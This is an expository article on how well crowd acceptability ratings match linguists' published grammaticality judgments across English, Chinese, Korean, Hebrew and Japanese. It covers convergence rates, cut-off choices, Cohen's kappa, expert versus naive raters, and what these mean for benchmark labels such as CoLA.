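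An unintended meaning can also spoil a test. One author starred a sentence with the verb *huí*, in the sense "return", to show that the verb can't stand alone in that construction. But *huí* can also mean "reply", and with that meaning the sentence may be fine. The paired sentence, "You carefully crawl", was meant to be acceptable but was odd for reasons unrelated to grammar. The pair's failure is therefore little evidence against the author's claim.

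The language may also have changed. Grammars have long described the Chinese passive with *bèi* as a form for unpleasant events, and one article accordingly marked "I was praised" as bad and "I was criticized" as good. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, speakers rated both near the top of the scale. Other recent work also finds *bèi* with pleasant events, so the older judgment may once have been right. Linzen and Oseki raise the same possibility for their results, since most of the articles they used appeared in the 1980s and 1990s and their raters were probably at least a generation younger than the articles' authors.

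### Is it a matter of dialect?

When raters don't confirm a linguist's judgment of an example, the linguist can reply that they speak a different dialect, and sometimes that is true. "The car needs washed" is normal English for some Americans and wrong for others. If dialect leads half the raters to prefer one sentence of a pair and half to prefer the other, their answers cancel out in the average and the contrast seems not to exist.

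Linzen and Oseki looked for opposed dialects in the individual ratings. For each speaker, they subtracted the rating of the starred sentence from the rating of its partner. Two opposed dialects should produce two clusters of differences, one on each side of zero, but each contrast seemed to have only one cluster. This makes an even split unlikely, but a handful of speakers may still agree with the author, because so few people wouldn't form a visible cluster.

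Some linguists go further and argue that a published judgment describes only the author's idiolect, or personal variety of the language, so a crowd can't refute it. Linzen and Oseki concede that they can't disprove this. But on this view the judgment is a fact about one person, whereas the articles containing these judgments make claims about Hebrew or Japanese. Schütze's safeguard applies here too, so anyone who blames dialect for a failed replication should show independently that the dialect exists.

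Hu and colleagues tested the effect of background more directly. Their Beijing participants had grown up with Mandarin, and their Guangzhou participants with both Mandarin and Cantonese. The two languages differ so much that Beijing listeners in an earlier study recognized only 34 percent of the words that Guangzhou speakers said. In the rating task, 26 of the 337 pairs passed in one city and failed in the other. That number overstates the disagreement, because a contrast near the threshold for significance can pass in one group and narrowly fail in another by chance. When Hu and colleagues retested these 26 pairs by forced choice, only three still gave different results in the two cities. Seven pairs that had failed in both cities by rating also gave different results by forced choice, which brought the total to ten, or 3 percent of the sample.

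In one of the three pairs, both sentences mean "He once wrote a book that was very interesting". Mandarin puts a classifier, a kind of measure word, between "one" and "book", and the linguists starred the version without "one". Guangzhou speakers agreed with them, while Beijing speakers were more tolerant of it. Cantonese prefers to leave out "one" here, so the Guangzhou speakers weren't simply carrying a Cantonese habit over into Mandarin. The 2022 presentation suggests that bilinguals are very sensitive to the boundary between their languages, though one pair is weak evidence.

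Dialect therefore explains few of the failures in this sample. Hu and colleagues also found that it made no difference whether an article's first author grew up in mainland China. They caution that Mandarin is widely spoken in Guangzhou, and that people from remote areas where it is truly a second language might judge differently.

Other differences in background may matter. Song, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Different Ways to Test Acceptability Judgments*, found that social variables can affect judgments of Korean. *An Experimental Study on Korean EFL Students’ Acceptability Judgment on Korean Sentences* reports that students of English judged Korean sentences differently from other students, and attributes the difference to a weakening of their first language. If that is right, the same weakening could affect linguists who work mainly in English.

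### Comparing the rates

| Language | Study | Pairs | Task and criterion | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Sprouse and colleagues | Random, one journal | Rating, one- or two-tailed test | 93% |
| Korean | Song and colleagues | Random, one journal | Rating, one-tailed test | 88% |
| Chinese | Hu and colleagues | Random, ten journals | Rating, two-tailed test | 86% |
| English | Sprouse and colleagues | Random, one journal | Forced choice on all pairs, mixed model | 95% |
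| Chinese | Hu and colleagues | Random, ten journals | Rating, failures retested by forced choice | 92% |
| English | Sprouse and Almeida | Whole textbook | Magnitude estimation and yes/no | at least 98% |
| Chinese | Chen and colleagues | Textbook | Rating | 89% |
| Chinese | Chen and colleagues | Textbook | Rating, failures retested by forced choice | 97% |
| Korean | Song and colleagues | Two journal volumes | Rating | 85% |
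| Hebrew | Linzen and Oseki | Chosen as doubtful | Rating, two-tailed test | 50% |
| Japanese | Linzen and Oseki | Chosen as doubtful | Rating, two-tailed test | 71% |

The fairest comparison is between the random journal samples that people rated on a scale, at 93 percent for English, 88 percent for Korean and 86 percent for Chinese. The English 95 percent and the Chinese 92 percent are less comparable, because the English rate comes from forced choices on every pair, while the Chinese rate counts forced choices only for pairs that had failed in the rating task. The textbook studies are roughly comparable with each other. The Hebrew and Japanese rates should not be included in any of these comparisons.

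English does better in each comparison, but part of its lead over Chinese comes from the size of the experiments. Sprouse and colleagues collected about 104 ratings for each sentence type, spread over eight versions, while Hu and colleagues collected about 30 per city for a single version. The smallest difference that a test can reliably detect shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so a difference had to be almost twice as large for the Chinese experiment to detect it. When Linzen and Oseki reanalyzed the answers of only 20 speakers per language, the number of contrasts that passed fell from seven to four in Hebrew and from ten to seven in Japanese.

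The gap narrows when we count only the direction of each difference, whether or not it is significant. The supposedly better Chinese sentence had the higher average rating in 94 percent of pairs in each city, compared with 97 percent in the English rating task. Even the remaining three percentage points may not reflect worse judgments, because small samples can reverse a weak contrast by chance.

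The Korean result is harder to explain this way, because the 2017 study collected up to about 119 ratings per sentence. It also fits poorly with the idea that examples fail because no reviewer speaks the language. Reviewers for a Korean journal about Korean syntax presumably speak Korean, yet the journal's examples have about the same convergence rate as the Chinese sample. However, the five-point gap between Korean and English could be partly due to chance in which pairs the researchers sampled.

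Linzen and Oseki also compared their results with English in two ways, which gave conflicting results. Of the 13 English contrasts whose authors had hedged with a question mark, only one failed in the rating task, far fewer than in Hebrew or Japanese. But of the 20 English contrasts with the smallest measured effects, 11 failed. The second comparison is close to circular, since contrasts with small effects are the most likely to miss significance. A better test would have native-speaking linguists pick doubtful English examples, as they did for Hebrew and Japanese, and then have a crowd rate them.

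Hebrew, Japanese, Korean and Chinese have millions of speakers and established communities of linguists. Linzen and Oseki expect failures to be at least as common in languages with fewer linguists, and mention Estonian, Maltese and Chichewa as less represented in the field. Recruiting a hundred raters is also hardest for those languages.

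## Why do experts and crowds agree less about single sentences?

The convergence rates for English, Korean and Chinese journals come from pairs of sentences, whereas CoLA labels each sentence on its own. Crowds agree with published judgments noticeably less when experimenters test sentences one at a time.

### An order and a label

Suppose speakers rate two sentences from 1 to 7, and the unmarked one averages 6.2 while the starred one averages 5.1. The order matches the linguist's judgment, and with enough raters the gap will be significant, so the pair counts as agreement. But both averages are well above the scale's midpoint of 4. Anyone who splits the ratings into two labels there will call both sentences acceptable, and the star will count as wrong. If the averages are 3.0 and 1.9, the gap is the same, but both sentences fall below the midpoint, so the linguist's label for the unmarked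 sentence counts as wrong instead.

Labelling both sentences in a pair correctly is a harder test than ranking them correctly. If the unmarked sentence is rated above the cut-off and the starred one below it, the ranking must also be correct. But the ranking can be correct when both ratings fall on the same side of the cut-off, and then only one of the two labels is correct.

Many pairs in Sprouse and colleagues' data have the right order but a wrong label. The table below shows four of them, with average z-scores from the Likert task. Each score covers eight versions of the sentence, but the table shows only the published one.

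| Starred sentence | z | Unmarked partner | z | Chose the partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John believes without a doubt his team will win. | 0.59 | John believes without a doubt that his team will win. | 1.02 | 88 of 103 |
| The ball perfectly rolled down the hill. | 0.77 | The ball rolled perfectly down the hill. | 0.94 | 80 of 103 |
| There has been considered a man sick. | −1.07 | There has been a man considered sick. | −0.33 | 103 of 104 |
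| Who did that Mary was going out with bother you? | −1.13 | That Mary was going out with Luke bothered you. | −0.23 | 86 of 100 |

In the first two pairs, speakers clearly notice the difference the linguist reported, yet they rate the starred sentence well above their own average. In the last two, they strongly prefer the unmarked sentence but don't like either sentence much.

Both sentences in the last pair have a whole clause as their subject, "that Mary was going out with" somebody, which is clumsy in any sentence. The clumsiness lowers both ratings, so its effect mostly cancels out when we compare them, but it fully affects the rating of either sentence alone. Subtracting one rating from the other removes only the effects of what the two sentences share. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), which uses differences between ratings from this and similar experiments,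 notes that published pairs vary widely in how similar they are. For example, one pair in the 2013 sample compares "Sarah saw pictures of" with "Kerry attempted to study physics".

Sometimes a researcher who writes a pair of sentences means only that one is more acceptable than the other. Popa and colleagues say this explicitly about their 20 Romanian pairs, in which both sentences are grammatical, but a star in a journal article has no note explaining whether it is meant only as a comparison.

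### Looking for the border in the 2013 ratings

Sprouse and colleagues also tested labels in a secondary analysis. They set aside the 13 sentence types with question marks, ranked the remaining 285 by average rating, and looked for the cut-off that best separated the starred types from the unmarked ones. The best cut-off left 28 types on the wrong side for magnitude estimation and 27 for Likert ratings. Labels and ratings therefore agreed about 90 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent agreement on the order of pairs in the forced-choice task.

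The gap is larger than it looks, because one figure is for sentences and the other is for pairs. The 27 types come from 27 different pairs, so about 18 percent of the pairs had a sentence on the wrong side. In the same ratings, only about 7 percent of pairs failed the two-tailed test of their order. In at least one of the two rating tasks, 30 types were on the wrong side. Eight of them belong to the eight pairs that failed in the preferred forced-choice analysis, and the other 22 belong to pairs that passed.

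Sprouse and colleagues warn against reading all of these cases as disagreements. Experimenters can z-score a crowd's ratings to correct for differences in how people use the scale, but they can't do this with published marks, because each author judged different sentences. One author may star a sentence that another would give two question marks, so a sentence can fall on the wrong side of a common cut-off even if its author and the crowd find it equally acceptable. Having a group of linguists rate one balanced set of sentences would reduce this problem, but it would no longer test the marks in the literature.

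Some authors also never meant their marks as labels. Željko Bošković and Howard Lasnik wrote in 2003 that their judgments "are intended as relative rather than absolute". Four of the 30 types on the wrong side come from that article, and three of them belong to pairs that passed in forced choice. It seems unfair to count these four as errors by Bošković and Lasnik, but they are still errors in any answer key that copies the marks.

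The method also favors agreement, because the researchers looked at the ratings first and then chose the cut-off that gave the fewest mismatches. Any cut-off fixed in advance would have given at least as many mismatches.

### Sentences without partners

Juzek and Häussler (2020), in *Data convergence in syntactic theory and the role of sentence pairs*, made single sentences the main test. They argue that syntacticians don't reason only from pairs of sentences. In their collection of examples from *Linguistic Inquiry*, 1,501 of the 2,619 standard acceptability judgments are unmarked. Even if every marked sentence were paired with a different unmarked one, 383 unmarked sentences would have no partner. For instance, "Chris helped Pat, but Sam didn't help her" matters to one article's argument but has no bad counterpart there.

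Theories also rank more than two sentences. Syntacticians call a phrase an island if speakers can't easily ask about part of it, as with the subject in the second Betsy question. They distinguish weak islands from strong ones:

- Which topic do you think that I talked about? (no island)
- Which topic did John ask who was talking about? (weak island)
- Which topic did you leave because Mary talked about? (strong island)

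The distinction holds only if the second question is worse than the first but better than the third. Other arguments need four sentences, as the Betsy experiment did, to test whether two violations together reduce acceptability by more than the sum of their separate effects. Syntacticians also build on each other's examples, which works only if a star means roughly the same thing in different articles.

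Islands are a good reason to compare more than two sentences at a time, but a weaker reason to test labels. Speakers could reproduce a ranking of three questions while rating all three above the midpoint. Shared examples are a stronger reason to test labels, and so are unmarked sentences without partners. An author who prints an unmarked sentence on its own is relying on it being acceptable, and there is no ranking to check.

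Juzek and Häussler randomly drew 50 starred and 50 unmarked sentences, whether or not they belonged to a pair. They used only articles whose authors also had marks for intermediate cases, such as a question mark for a doubtful sentence, so the starred and unmarked sentences should have been clear cases. The researchers also screened out sentences that were obviously ambiguous or extremely complex. After exclusions, 111 speakers of American English rated all 100 sentences from 1 to 7.

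Twenty of the 100 averages fell on the wrong side of 4. These are some of them:

| Sentence | Author's mark | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| I read something yesterday John had recommended. | star | 6.08 |
| John pounded the yam yesterday to a very fine and juicy pulp. | star | 6.02 |
| October 1st, he came back. | star | 5.74 |
| There are a cat and a dog in the yard. | star | 4.54 |
| There will arrive a man tomorrow. | none | 3.33 |
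| Who must Bill have said that Susan married. | none | 3.02 |
| John is much taller than Mary than Bill is. | none | 2.50 |

Danny Fox starred the first example because it lacks "that" before "John had recommended". Nobody rated the version with "that" in this experiment. However, the first pair in the earlier table also compares sentences with and without "that", and speakers found both good but preferred the one with "that". Fox's contrast could well be real in the same way. The ratings of the sentence about the cat and dog, on the other hand, have a standard deviation of 2.31, which is very large on a seven-point scale, so the average of 4.54 hides a split between people who accept the sentence and people who don't.

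In response to the warning that authors use marks differently, Juzek and Häussler think the effect should be small, since colleagues and reviewers also check an author's judgments. They add that a large effect would itself be bad news, because syntacticians could no longer safely use one another's examples. Anyone who pools marks from many authors into one answer key would have the same problem. A wrong label affects a benchmark in much the same way whether the linguist heard the sentence differently or used the star differently.

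*Hot Topics Surrounding Acceptability Judgement Tasks*, an earlier account of the project by Häussler and Juzek, covers 200 sentences and puts the match "well below 90%". It also objects that Sprouse's team wrote some of the good partners in the pairwise study themselves, and may unknowingly have written sentences that would give the expected result. The results don't support this objection. The team wrote about a fifth of the partners, so if these had failed at the same rate as the rest, one or two of the eight failed pairs would have included one, and one did.

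### A thousand sentences

The largest test so far is *The Syntactic Acceptability Dataset (Preview)* (Juzek, 2024), which has 1,000 English sentences, half drawn at random from the textbook examples in CoLA and half from the *Linguistic Inquiry* collection. Juzek recruited 597 people online to rate 64 sentences each from 1 to 7. Excluding 58 people left 34,490 ratings, more than 30 per sentence. Sentences averaging above 4 counted as acceptable and those below 4 as unacceptable. Sentences averaging exactly 4 were given the original author's label, which can only raise agreement but probably affected few sentences.

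The crowd's label matched the author's for 83.3 percent of the sentences:

| Sentences | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All | 83.3% |
| From textbooks | 85.8% |
| From the journal | 80.8% |
| Marked good by the author | 89.3% |
| Marked bad by the author | 69.6% |

Expert labels and crowd ratings disagree on 14.2 percent of the sentences in the textbook half, close to the 13 percent of labels that a majority of speakers rejected in Warstadt and colleagues' own check of CoLA. The rate is five percentage points higher for the journal sentences, as one would expect if they are subtler. The journal half also has slightly more unacceptable sentences, but that explains less than one of the five points.

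Many of the average ratings are far from either end of the 1-to-7 scale. Juzek found 42.6 percent of them between 2.5 and 5.5, and 28.3 percent in the middle third. An even spread would give 50 and 33 percent, so the ratings bunch only a little toward the ends. When Juzek sorted the sentences from worst to best, the ratings rose almost in a straight line, without the steep jump that two clear classes would produce. A cut-off anywhere in the middle therefore has many sentences close to it, and a small change in a sentence's wording or in who rates it can move it across.

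The choice of cut-off can't explain every mismatch. "John perfectly rolled the ball" is starred in its original source, but its average rating is 6.22, which is too high for any sensible cut-off to make it unacceptable. Speakers also liked a similar sentence from the 2013 sample, "The ball perfectly rolled down the hill", though they preferred "perfectly" after the verb. If the same preference holds here, the linguist noticed a real effect of adverb position, but "unacceptable" still describes the sentence poorly.

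About three in ten sentences marked bad (starred) are rated acceptable, while only one in ten unmarked sentences are rated unacceptable. Juzek concludes that syntacticians reject many sentences that ordinary speakers find fairly good. Part of the imbalance may come from the cut-off. In the 2013 Likert ratings, with the best cut-off, the imbalance was reversed, with 12 percent of the unmarked types and only 7 percent of the starred ones on the wrong side. Raising a cut-off puts fewer starred sentences on the wrong side but more unmarked ones. In the magnitude estimation data, three cut-offs tied for the fewest mismatches. The lowest put 9 starred and 19 unmarked types on the wrong side, and the highest put 4 starred and 24 unmarked types there. The 69.6 percent figure therefore depends on both the labels and the choice of 4 as the cut-off.

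### How much agreement comes free?

Of the authors' labels in Juzek's dataset, 69.4 percent are "good". Someone who called every sentence good without reading it would agree with the authors 69.4 percent of the time. In the experiment with 50 starred and 50 unmarked sentences, the same strategy would score 50 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

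In the dataset, authors call 69.4 percent of sentences good, and the crowd's averages call about 71.3 percent good. Unrelated labels with these proportions would agree on about 58.3 percent of sentences. The actual agreement is 83.3 percent, so kappa is (0.833 − 0.583) / (1 − 0.583), or 0.60. In the smaller experiment, 80 percent agreement against an expected 50 percent also gives 0.60. The two studies found the same level of agreement after correcting for chance, and the larger one has a higher percentage only because a larger share of its sentences are good. The best cut-off for the 2013 Likert ratings gives a kappa of about 0.81.

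Juzek and Häussler themselves report a kappa of 0.457, which is conventionally considered moderate agreement. They calculated it from individual ratings instead of averages and left out every rating of 4. One person's rating is noisier than the average from 111 people, so a lower kappa is expected, and it isn't directly comparable with the others.

The same automatic agreement spoils a test that Juzek ran on language models. He trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict the labels and tested it on sentences held back from training. One version learned the experts' labels, another the crowd's, and a third only the crowd's labels for sentences near the ends of the rating scale. As a check, he also trained BERT to tell ordinary sentences from ones with scrambled word order.

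| Labels | Accuracy | Score for always answering "good" | Bad sentences caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' | 70% | 70% | 0 of 45 |
| Crowd's | 83% | 71% | 23 of 44 |
| Crowd's, ends of the scale only | 94% | 86% | 9 of 12 |
| Scrambled word order | 97% | 74% | 39 of 39 |

Juzek concludes that the model predicts grammaticality poorly and acceptability better. But the model trained on authors' labels called all 150 test sentences grammatical, so it had learned nothing useful about the difference. Its 70 percent accuracy is just the share of good sentences in the test. Training on a few hundred examples sometimes fails this way, and another run might not have. The crowd's labels may be easier to learn, since the model did learn something from them with equally little data. Showing that would take repeated runs and a score that gives no credit for always answering "good".

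### Cut-offs and versions

Measured by kappa, agreement is still higher in the 2013 analysis (about 0.81) than in the two later studies (0.60). The choice of cut-off explains part of this difference. Using a fixed midpoint means assuming that speakers put the border between good and bad at exactly 4, and Juzek and Häussler admit that this choice is arbitrary. Suppose three starred sentences average 2.0, 3.1 and 4.4, and three unmarked ones average 4.9, 5.8 and 6.5. A midpoint of 4 gives one mismatch, while a fitted cut-off of 4.6 gives none. In Juzek and Häussler's data, z-scoring reduced the mismatches from 20 to 15, which closed half the gap to the 2013 result.

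Agreement also depends on how many versions of each sentence type are rated. Sprouse and colleagues averaged over eight versions, while the later studies used only the published sentence. One example in the 2013 sample has a man who vows to "beard his tormentor", and a rater who has never met "beard" as a verb may mark it down regardless of its syntax. If a structure deserves a 4.5 and wording shifts the ratings of individual versions with a standard deviation of 0.6, a single version would fall below 4 about one time in five. The average of eight versions would have a standard deviation of only 0.6/√8, or 0.21, and would fall below 4 less than one time in a hundred.

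The studies also drew their sentences differently, and nobody has separated this cause from the others. An easy first step would be to fit a cut-off to Juzek's ratings, which are public, and see how far agreement rises above 83.3 percent.

However, testing more versions of each sentence wouldn't necessarily improve a benchmark's labels. Ratings of eight versions show whether speakers accept a type of sentence, which is usually what a syntactician wants to know. But CoLA labels individual sentences. If people reject one of them because of an odd verb, averaging over eight versions would correctly measure how acceptable the structure is but give that sentence the wrong label.

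## When experts and crowds disagree, who is right?

A badly placed cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable ratings can make a linguist's star, which marks a sentence as unacceptable, look mistaken. But it can't explain why speakers prefer a starred sentence to an unstarred one when they see the two side by side. In such cases the linguist may be wrong, the crowd may be wrong, or they may be judging different things.

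### The case for the crowd

A linguist who judges an example usually knows which answer would support the theory. Critics of informal methods, including Shimon Edelman and Morten Christiansen (2003) and Fernanda Ferreira (2005), have therefore wanted evidence from people with no stake in the outcome. *Naive v. expert intuitions* (Dąbrowska, 2010) gives examples of how expectations affect results in other fields. Observers who expected flatworms to contract and turn their heads in response to light recorded more of these movements than observers who didn't. Doctors in drug trials are more likely to record an improvement if they know that the patient is getting the real drug, and patients often report one after taking a placebo. Serious trials therefore don't tell the doctor or the patient which treatment the patient is getting. Dąbrowska argues that a linguist who judges their own example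 is like a doctor and a patient in one person, both of whom know the treatment.

Linguists also read many odd sentences, and repetition can make some bad sentences sound better, an effect called satiation. William Snyder found in 2000 that ordinary participants accepted certain island violations more often at the end of an experiment than at the beginning. He also wrote that many linguists admit they can no longer hear what is wrong with some standard examples and have memorized the published judgments. Those linguists' labels for these examples add no evidence beyond the published judgments.

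### The case for the expert

Ordinary speakers can dislike a sentence for many reasons, but a syntactician cares only about whether it is grammatical. Someone may mark down "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", for example, because it makes no sense. If Newmeyer is right, linguists have practice in setting aside reasons like this, which should also help them judge long sentences.

The philosopher Michael Devitt argues more generally that every quick judgment depends on what the person already believes about the subject, and that better beliefs make for more reliable judgments. Linguists have better theories of language than other people, he reasons, so their intuitions should be more reliable too. Gross and Culbertson summarize and dispute this argument in *Revisited Linguistic Intuitions*.

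Devitt and the critics agree that theory influences linguists' judgments. This helps if the theory is right and does damage if it is wrong. But the judgments are supposed to help decide whether the theory is right, so we can't assume that it is when deciding whether to trust experts over crowds. The obvious test is to have both groups judge the same sentences.

### Linguists and students judge the same questions

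The early comparisons gave conflicting results. In 1973 Spencer collected ordinary speakers' judgments of 150 sentences from the linguistics literature. The speakers agreed among themselves on more than 80 percent of the sentences, but agreed with the published judgments on only about half. In 1977 Snow and Meijer found that linguists and other speakers of Dutch ranked sentences with unusual word orders in much the same way, with a correlation of 0.89.

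Later tests of single sentences found agreement of 80 to 83 percent, so Spencer's result is less damaging than it sounds. Dąbrowska also points out that Spencer compared a group with individuals. One linguist's judgment is less reliable than the average of many people's, even if theory hasn't distorted it, and averaging the judgments of twenty linguists would fix that without a crowd.

Dąbrowska's own experiment avoids the problem by averaging over 38 linguists and 38 students of English literature, all native speakers. They rated 72 sentences from 1 to 5, four of each of 18 types. Most of the sentences were questions in which "what" belongs to a lower clause, or statements that matched those questions. Dąbrowska chose this construction because people use it in a very narrow way. Of 423 such questions in recorded British speech, 86 percent had "think" or "say" as the main verb, and nearly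 all the rest of the main clause was equally predictable. Syntax books contain much stranger ones. These are some of the average ratings:

| Sentence | Students | Linguists |
|---|---|---|
| What do you think the witness will say if they don't intervene? | 4.31 | 4.93 |
| Claire would believe that Jo thinks he said something at the court hearing. | 3.14 | 4.57 |
| What would Claire believe that Jo thinks he said at the court hearing? | 2.54 | 3.95 |
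| *What did you say that works even better? | 2.50 | 2.28 |
| *His cousin doesn't thinks we lied because we were afraid. | 2.41 | 1.82 |
| *What did Claire make the claim that she read in a book? | 1.69 | 1.83 |
| *Her husband not claimed they asked where we were going. | 1.31 | 1.15 |

Linguists and students disagree mainly about the sentences that linguists call grammatical. Linguists gave these an average rating of 4.64 and students 3.67, while their averages for the ungrammatical sentences were close, at 1.77 and 1.98. Linguists rated the worst grammatical type (3.95) well above the best ungrammatical one (2.28), but students rated the two almost equally.

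Yet both groups put the sentences in a similar order. Ranking all 18 types by each group's averages gives a correlation of about 0.87, close to the Dutch result. So an expert and a crowd could agree on which sentence in most pairs is more acceptable and still disagree about where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

Dąbrowska offers two explanations for the difference. Linguists may believe that a rule applies to every sentence with the right structure, whatever its verbs, and so rate the odd question about Claire and Jo by its structure. Or they may have read so many odd questions that such questions now sound normal to them, in which case their own English has changed.

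The evidence for the exposure explanation is mixed. Syntax books put "that" at the start of the lower clause in 52 percent of their examples, compared with 5 percent in speech, so exposure should have made linguists tolerant of it. But adding "that" to the ordinary question lowered linguists' ratings by 0.57 and students' by 0.47. Exposure can, however, explain another result that simple theory bias can't. The question about Claire's claim breaks a restriction that generative linguists, who work in Chomsky's tradition, have studied for decades. They have the strongest theoretical reason to reject it, but the 16 generative linguists rated such questions considerably higher than the 17 who worked in rival functional or cognitive frameworks. Satiation would produce this difference, although experiments have given conflicting results on whether this particular kind of sentence satiates.

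The comparison has weaknesses. The linguists were older and had more education, and only 29 of the 206 Dąbrowska emailed replied. They also knew that students had already judged the sentences. Dąbrowska asked them to rely on intuition instead of professional knowledge, which should have brought the groups closer together, but several said this was extremely difficult. That is fairly good evidence that expertise affects the ratings, though not that it makes them worse.

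### How much training makes a difference?

Culbertson and Gross, in *Are Linguists Better Subjects?* (2009), tested Devitt's claim with four groups instead of two. The first had substantial research experience in syntax, the second had taken at least one syntax course, the third had studied some cognitive science but no syntax, and the fourth had been to college but had studied neither. All four groups judged 73 sentences by whether they would or could say them in suitable circumstances.

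The first three groups were consistent, both within each group and with one another, but the fourth was not. Culbertson and Gross conclude that subjects need only minimal familiarity with this sort of task, and that further knowledge of linguistics adds nothing. Someone who has never encountered the idea of judging a sentence's form separately from its meaning or politeness may not know what the experimenter wants.

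Devitt replied that the groups may have understood the instructions differently, and that the sentences may have been too easy. Gross and Culbertson have a good answer to the first objection, because the instructions spelled out what "sounds good" meant. The second is harder to dismiss. Everyone in the first three groups might know enough to judge those 73 sentences, yet the specialists might still do better on difficult ones. Groups can also share a mistake, so consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy.

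The fourth group matters most for crowd ratings, because most people who take online surveys have never studied cognitive science either.

### Eight pairs that failed

In *Linguistic Judgments As Evidence*, Gross reports Jon Sprouse's argument that theory bias must be rare. If theory misled linguists, ordinary speakers should sometimes prefer the sentence that linguists judged worse, but they did so for only 1 to 2 percent of the pairs in the 2013 journal sample. However, a biased linguist may also hear a difference where there is none, and the crowd would then show no preference. The argument therefore counts only against bias that makes linguists prefer the sentence ordinary speakers find worse.

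The pairs that failed give a closer view. These are the eight that Sprouse and colleagues could not confirm in their preferred forced-choice analysis:

| Author | Unmarked partner | Marked sentence | Forced choice | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazout | There is likely to appear a man. | There is likely a man to appear. | reversed | reversed |
| Phillips | Wallace stood more buckets than Gromit did in the garage. | Wallace stood more buckets in the garage than Gromit did in the basement. | reversed | reversed |
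| Fox | John wants for everyone to have fun that you do. | John wants for everyone you do to have fun. | no difference | no difference |
| Richards | What did you give to whom? | To whom did you give what? | no difference | no difference |
| López | We proclaimed John to the public to be a hero. | We proclaimed to the public John to be a hero. | reversed | no difference |
| Bhatt | I expect that everyone will visit Mary that you do. | I expect that everyone you do will visit Mary. | reversed, perhaps by chance | mostly no difference |
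| Haegeman | Bill knows that such books John only reads at home. | Bill asked if such books John only reads at home. | no difference | as published, in the Likert task only |
| Bošković | That John likes Mary Jane didn't believe. | John likes Mary Jane didn't believe. | as published, but borderline | no difference |

In seven of the eight pairs, raters scored the unmarked sentence below the best cut-off in at least one rating task. In the eighth, Richards's pair, they scored both sentences above it. The crowd therefore disagreed with linguists mainly about sentences that linguists called good, as in Dąbrowska's experiment.

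The disagreement over Hazout's pair may come from the word "likely". Many Americans use it to mean "probably", as in "There is likely a man at the door". A reader can then take "There is likely a man to appear" to mean that there is probably a man who is due to appear, with the same structure as "There is a man to see you". That is a different structure from the one Hazout marked as bad. Replacing "likely" with "certain", which doesn't work as an adverb, would test this explanation. If speakers still preferred "There is certain a man to appear", the misreading couldn't be the cause.

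The misreading wouldn't explain why speakers dislike the other sentence in the pair, "There is likely to appear a man". That dislike is probably real, since Juzek and Häussler's raters also disliked the similar "There will arrive a man tomorrow". Such sentences sound literary, which linguists may disregard more readily than crowd raters do.

The sentences in Phillips's pair differ in more than one way. The marked sentence gives a location for each man's buckets, while its partner gives only one location, at the end. A reader who takes "in the garage" to describe only Gromit's buckets is left with "Wallace stood more buckets", which is incomplete because "stood" in this sense needs a location. The intended reading, that Wallace stood more buckets in the garage than Gromit did, takes some effort to find. The reversal may therefore be due to the partner being hard to read, and so provide little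 evidence about the restriction Phillips had in mind.

The expert's judgment of Richards's pair is harder to defend. Both sentences are short, so misreading is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps schooling raises the ratings of "To whom did you give what?", because teachers approve of "to whom". Or the contrast may appear only with a particular intonation, or in a conversation that calls for a list of gifts and recipients. An experimenter could test these ideas by using "Who did you give what to?" or by adding a context before each question. If the difference still failed to appear, the simplest conclusion would be that most speakers don't share the expert's judgment.

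### Asking the raters what they read

In "Acceptability ratings cannot be taken at face value", a chapter of *Linguistic Intuitions* (2020), Schütze investigated whether participants misread the sentences they rate. Linguists have a motive to assume so when their examples fail. He ran three follow-ups to an earlier study that compared journal judgments with crowd ratings. Participants first rated written sentences on a computer, as in the original study. An experimenter then interviewed them about particular ratings to learn what they took each sentence to mean, how they had grouped its words, and whether they had missed an important word.

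Schütze argues that rating studies may underestimate how often crowds and linguists agree, because participants can easily rate something other than the structure in question. For example, a participant might skip a small word and so judge a different sentence, or find an unintended meaning, as Chinese raters may have done with a verb that means both "return" and "reply".

People interviewed about a low rating may invent a reason for it, and an interviewer who knows the published judgment may steer them toward it. Some ratings also match the published judgment by luck, as when someone rejects a starred sentence because they misread it. A fair correction has to remove those ratings too, because removing just the misreadings that caused disagreement can only raise the convergence rate, as with the retests of failed pairs.

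### When first impressions mislead everyone

Two well-known cases show, without relying on anyone's intuition, that first impressions are a poor guide to structure. One is centre embedding, as in "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt". People reject this sentence, although each of its three subjects has a verb. Removing "killed" leaves "The rat the cat the dog chased ate the malt", in which "the cat" has no verb. Frank and Ernst (2018) confirmed in *Judgements about double-embedded relative clauses differ between languages* that English speakers nevertheless find sentences of this kind more acceptable and easier to understand when the middle verb is missing, while Dutch speakers judging Dutch sentences do not.

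Nobody concludes that English grammar requires a subject without a verb. Recruiting more raters wouldn't help, because averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person, and here most people make the same error.

The comparative illusion is the opposite case. "More people have been to Berlin than I have" has the same fault as the sentence about Russia and sounds just as natural. Asking for a paraphrase of the sentence exposes the problem.

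Linguists find the rat sentence hard and the Berlin sentence natural, like everyone else, but they differ in taking a second look. Gross and Culbertson similarly argue, against Devitt, that linguists may be better at recognizing that a centre-embedded sentence is grammatical without being any better at judging how acceptable it is. An expert who calls the rat sentence good and a crowd that calls it bad can both be right, because the expert is reporting an analysis of its grammar while the crowd is reporting how it sounds.

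But theory can also influence a second look. Gross warns that linguists who serve as their own subjects risk confusing what they are trying to explain with their explanation of it. The judgments about the rat and Berlin sentences are safe from this because anyone can check them by counting verbs or attempting a paraphrase. An appeal to memory limits in a new case needs similar support, and Gross notes that efforts to find further effects of working memory on acceptability have so far had no clear success.

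### Telling the cases apart

A disagreement counts against the expert when raters understand the sentence as the author intended and still don't hear the contrast. The case is stronger if the result holds across several versions and contexts, and if linguists with no stake in the theory agree with the crowd. The Chinese claim about "prevent" comes close to meeting this standard, because speakers clearly preferred the sentence that the article called bad. Richards's pair would be a similar case if raters still heard no contrast in a suitable context.

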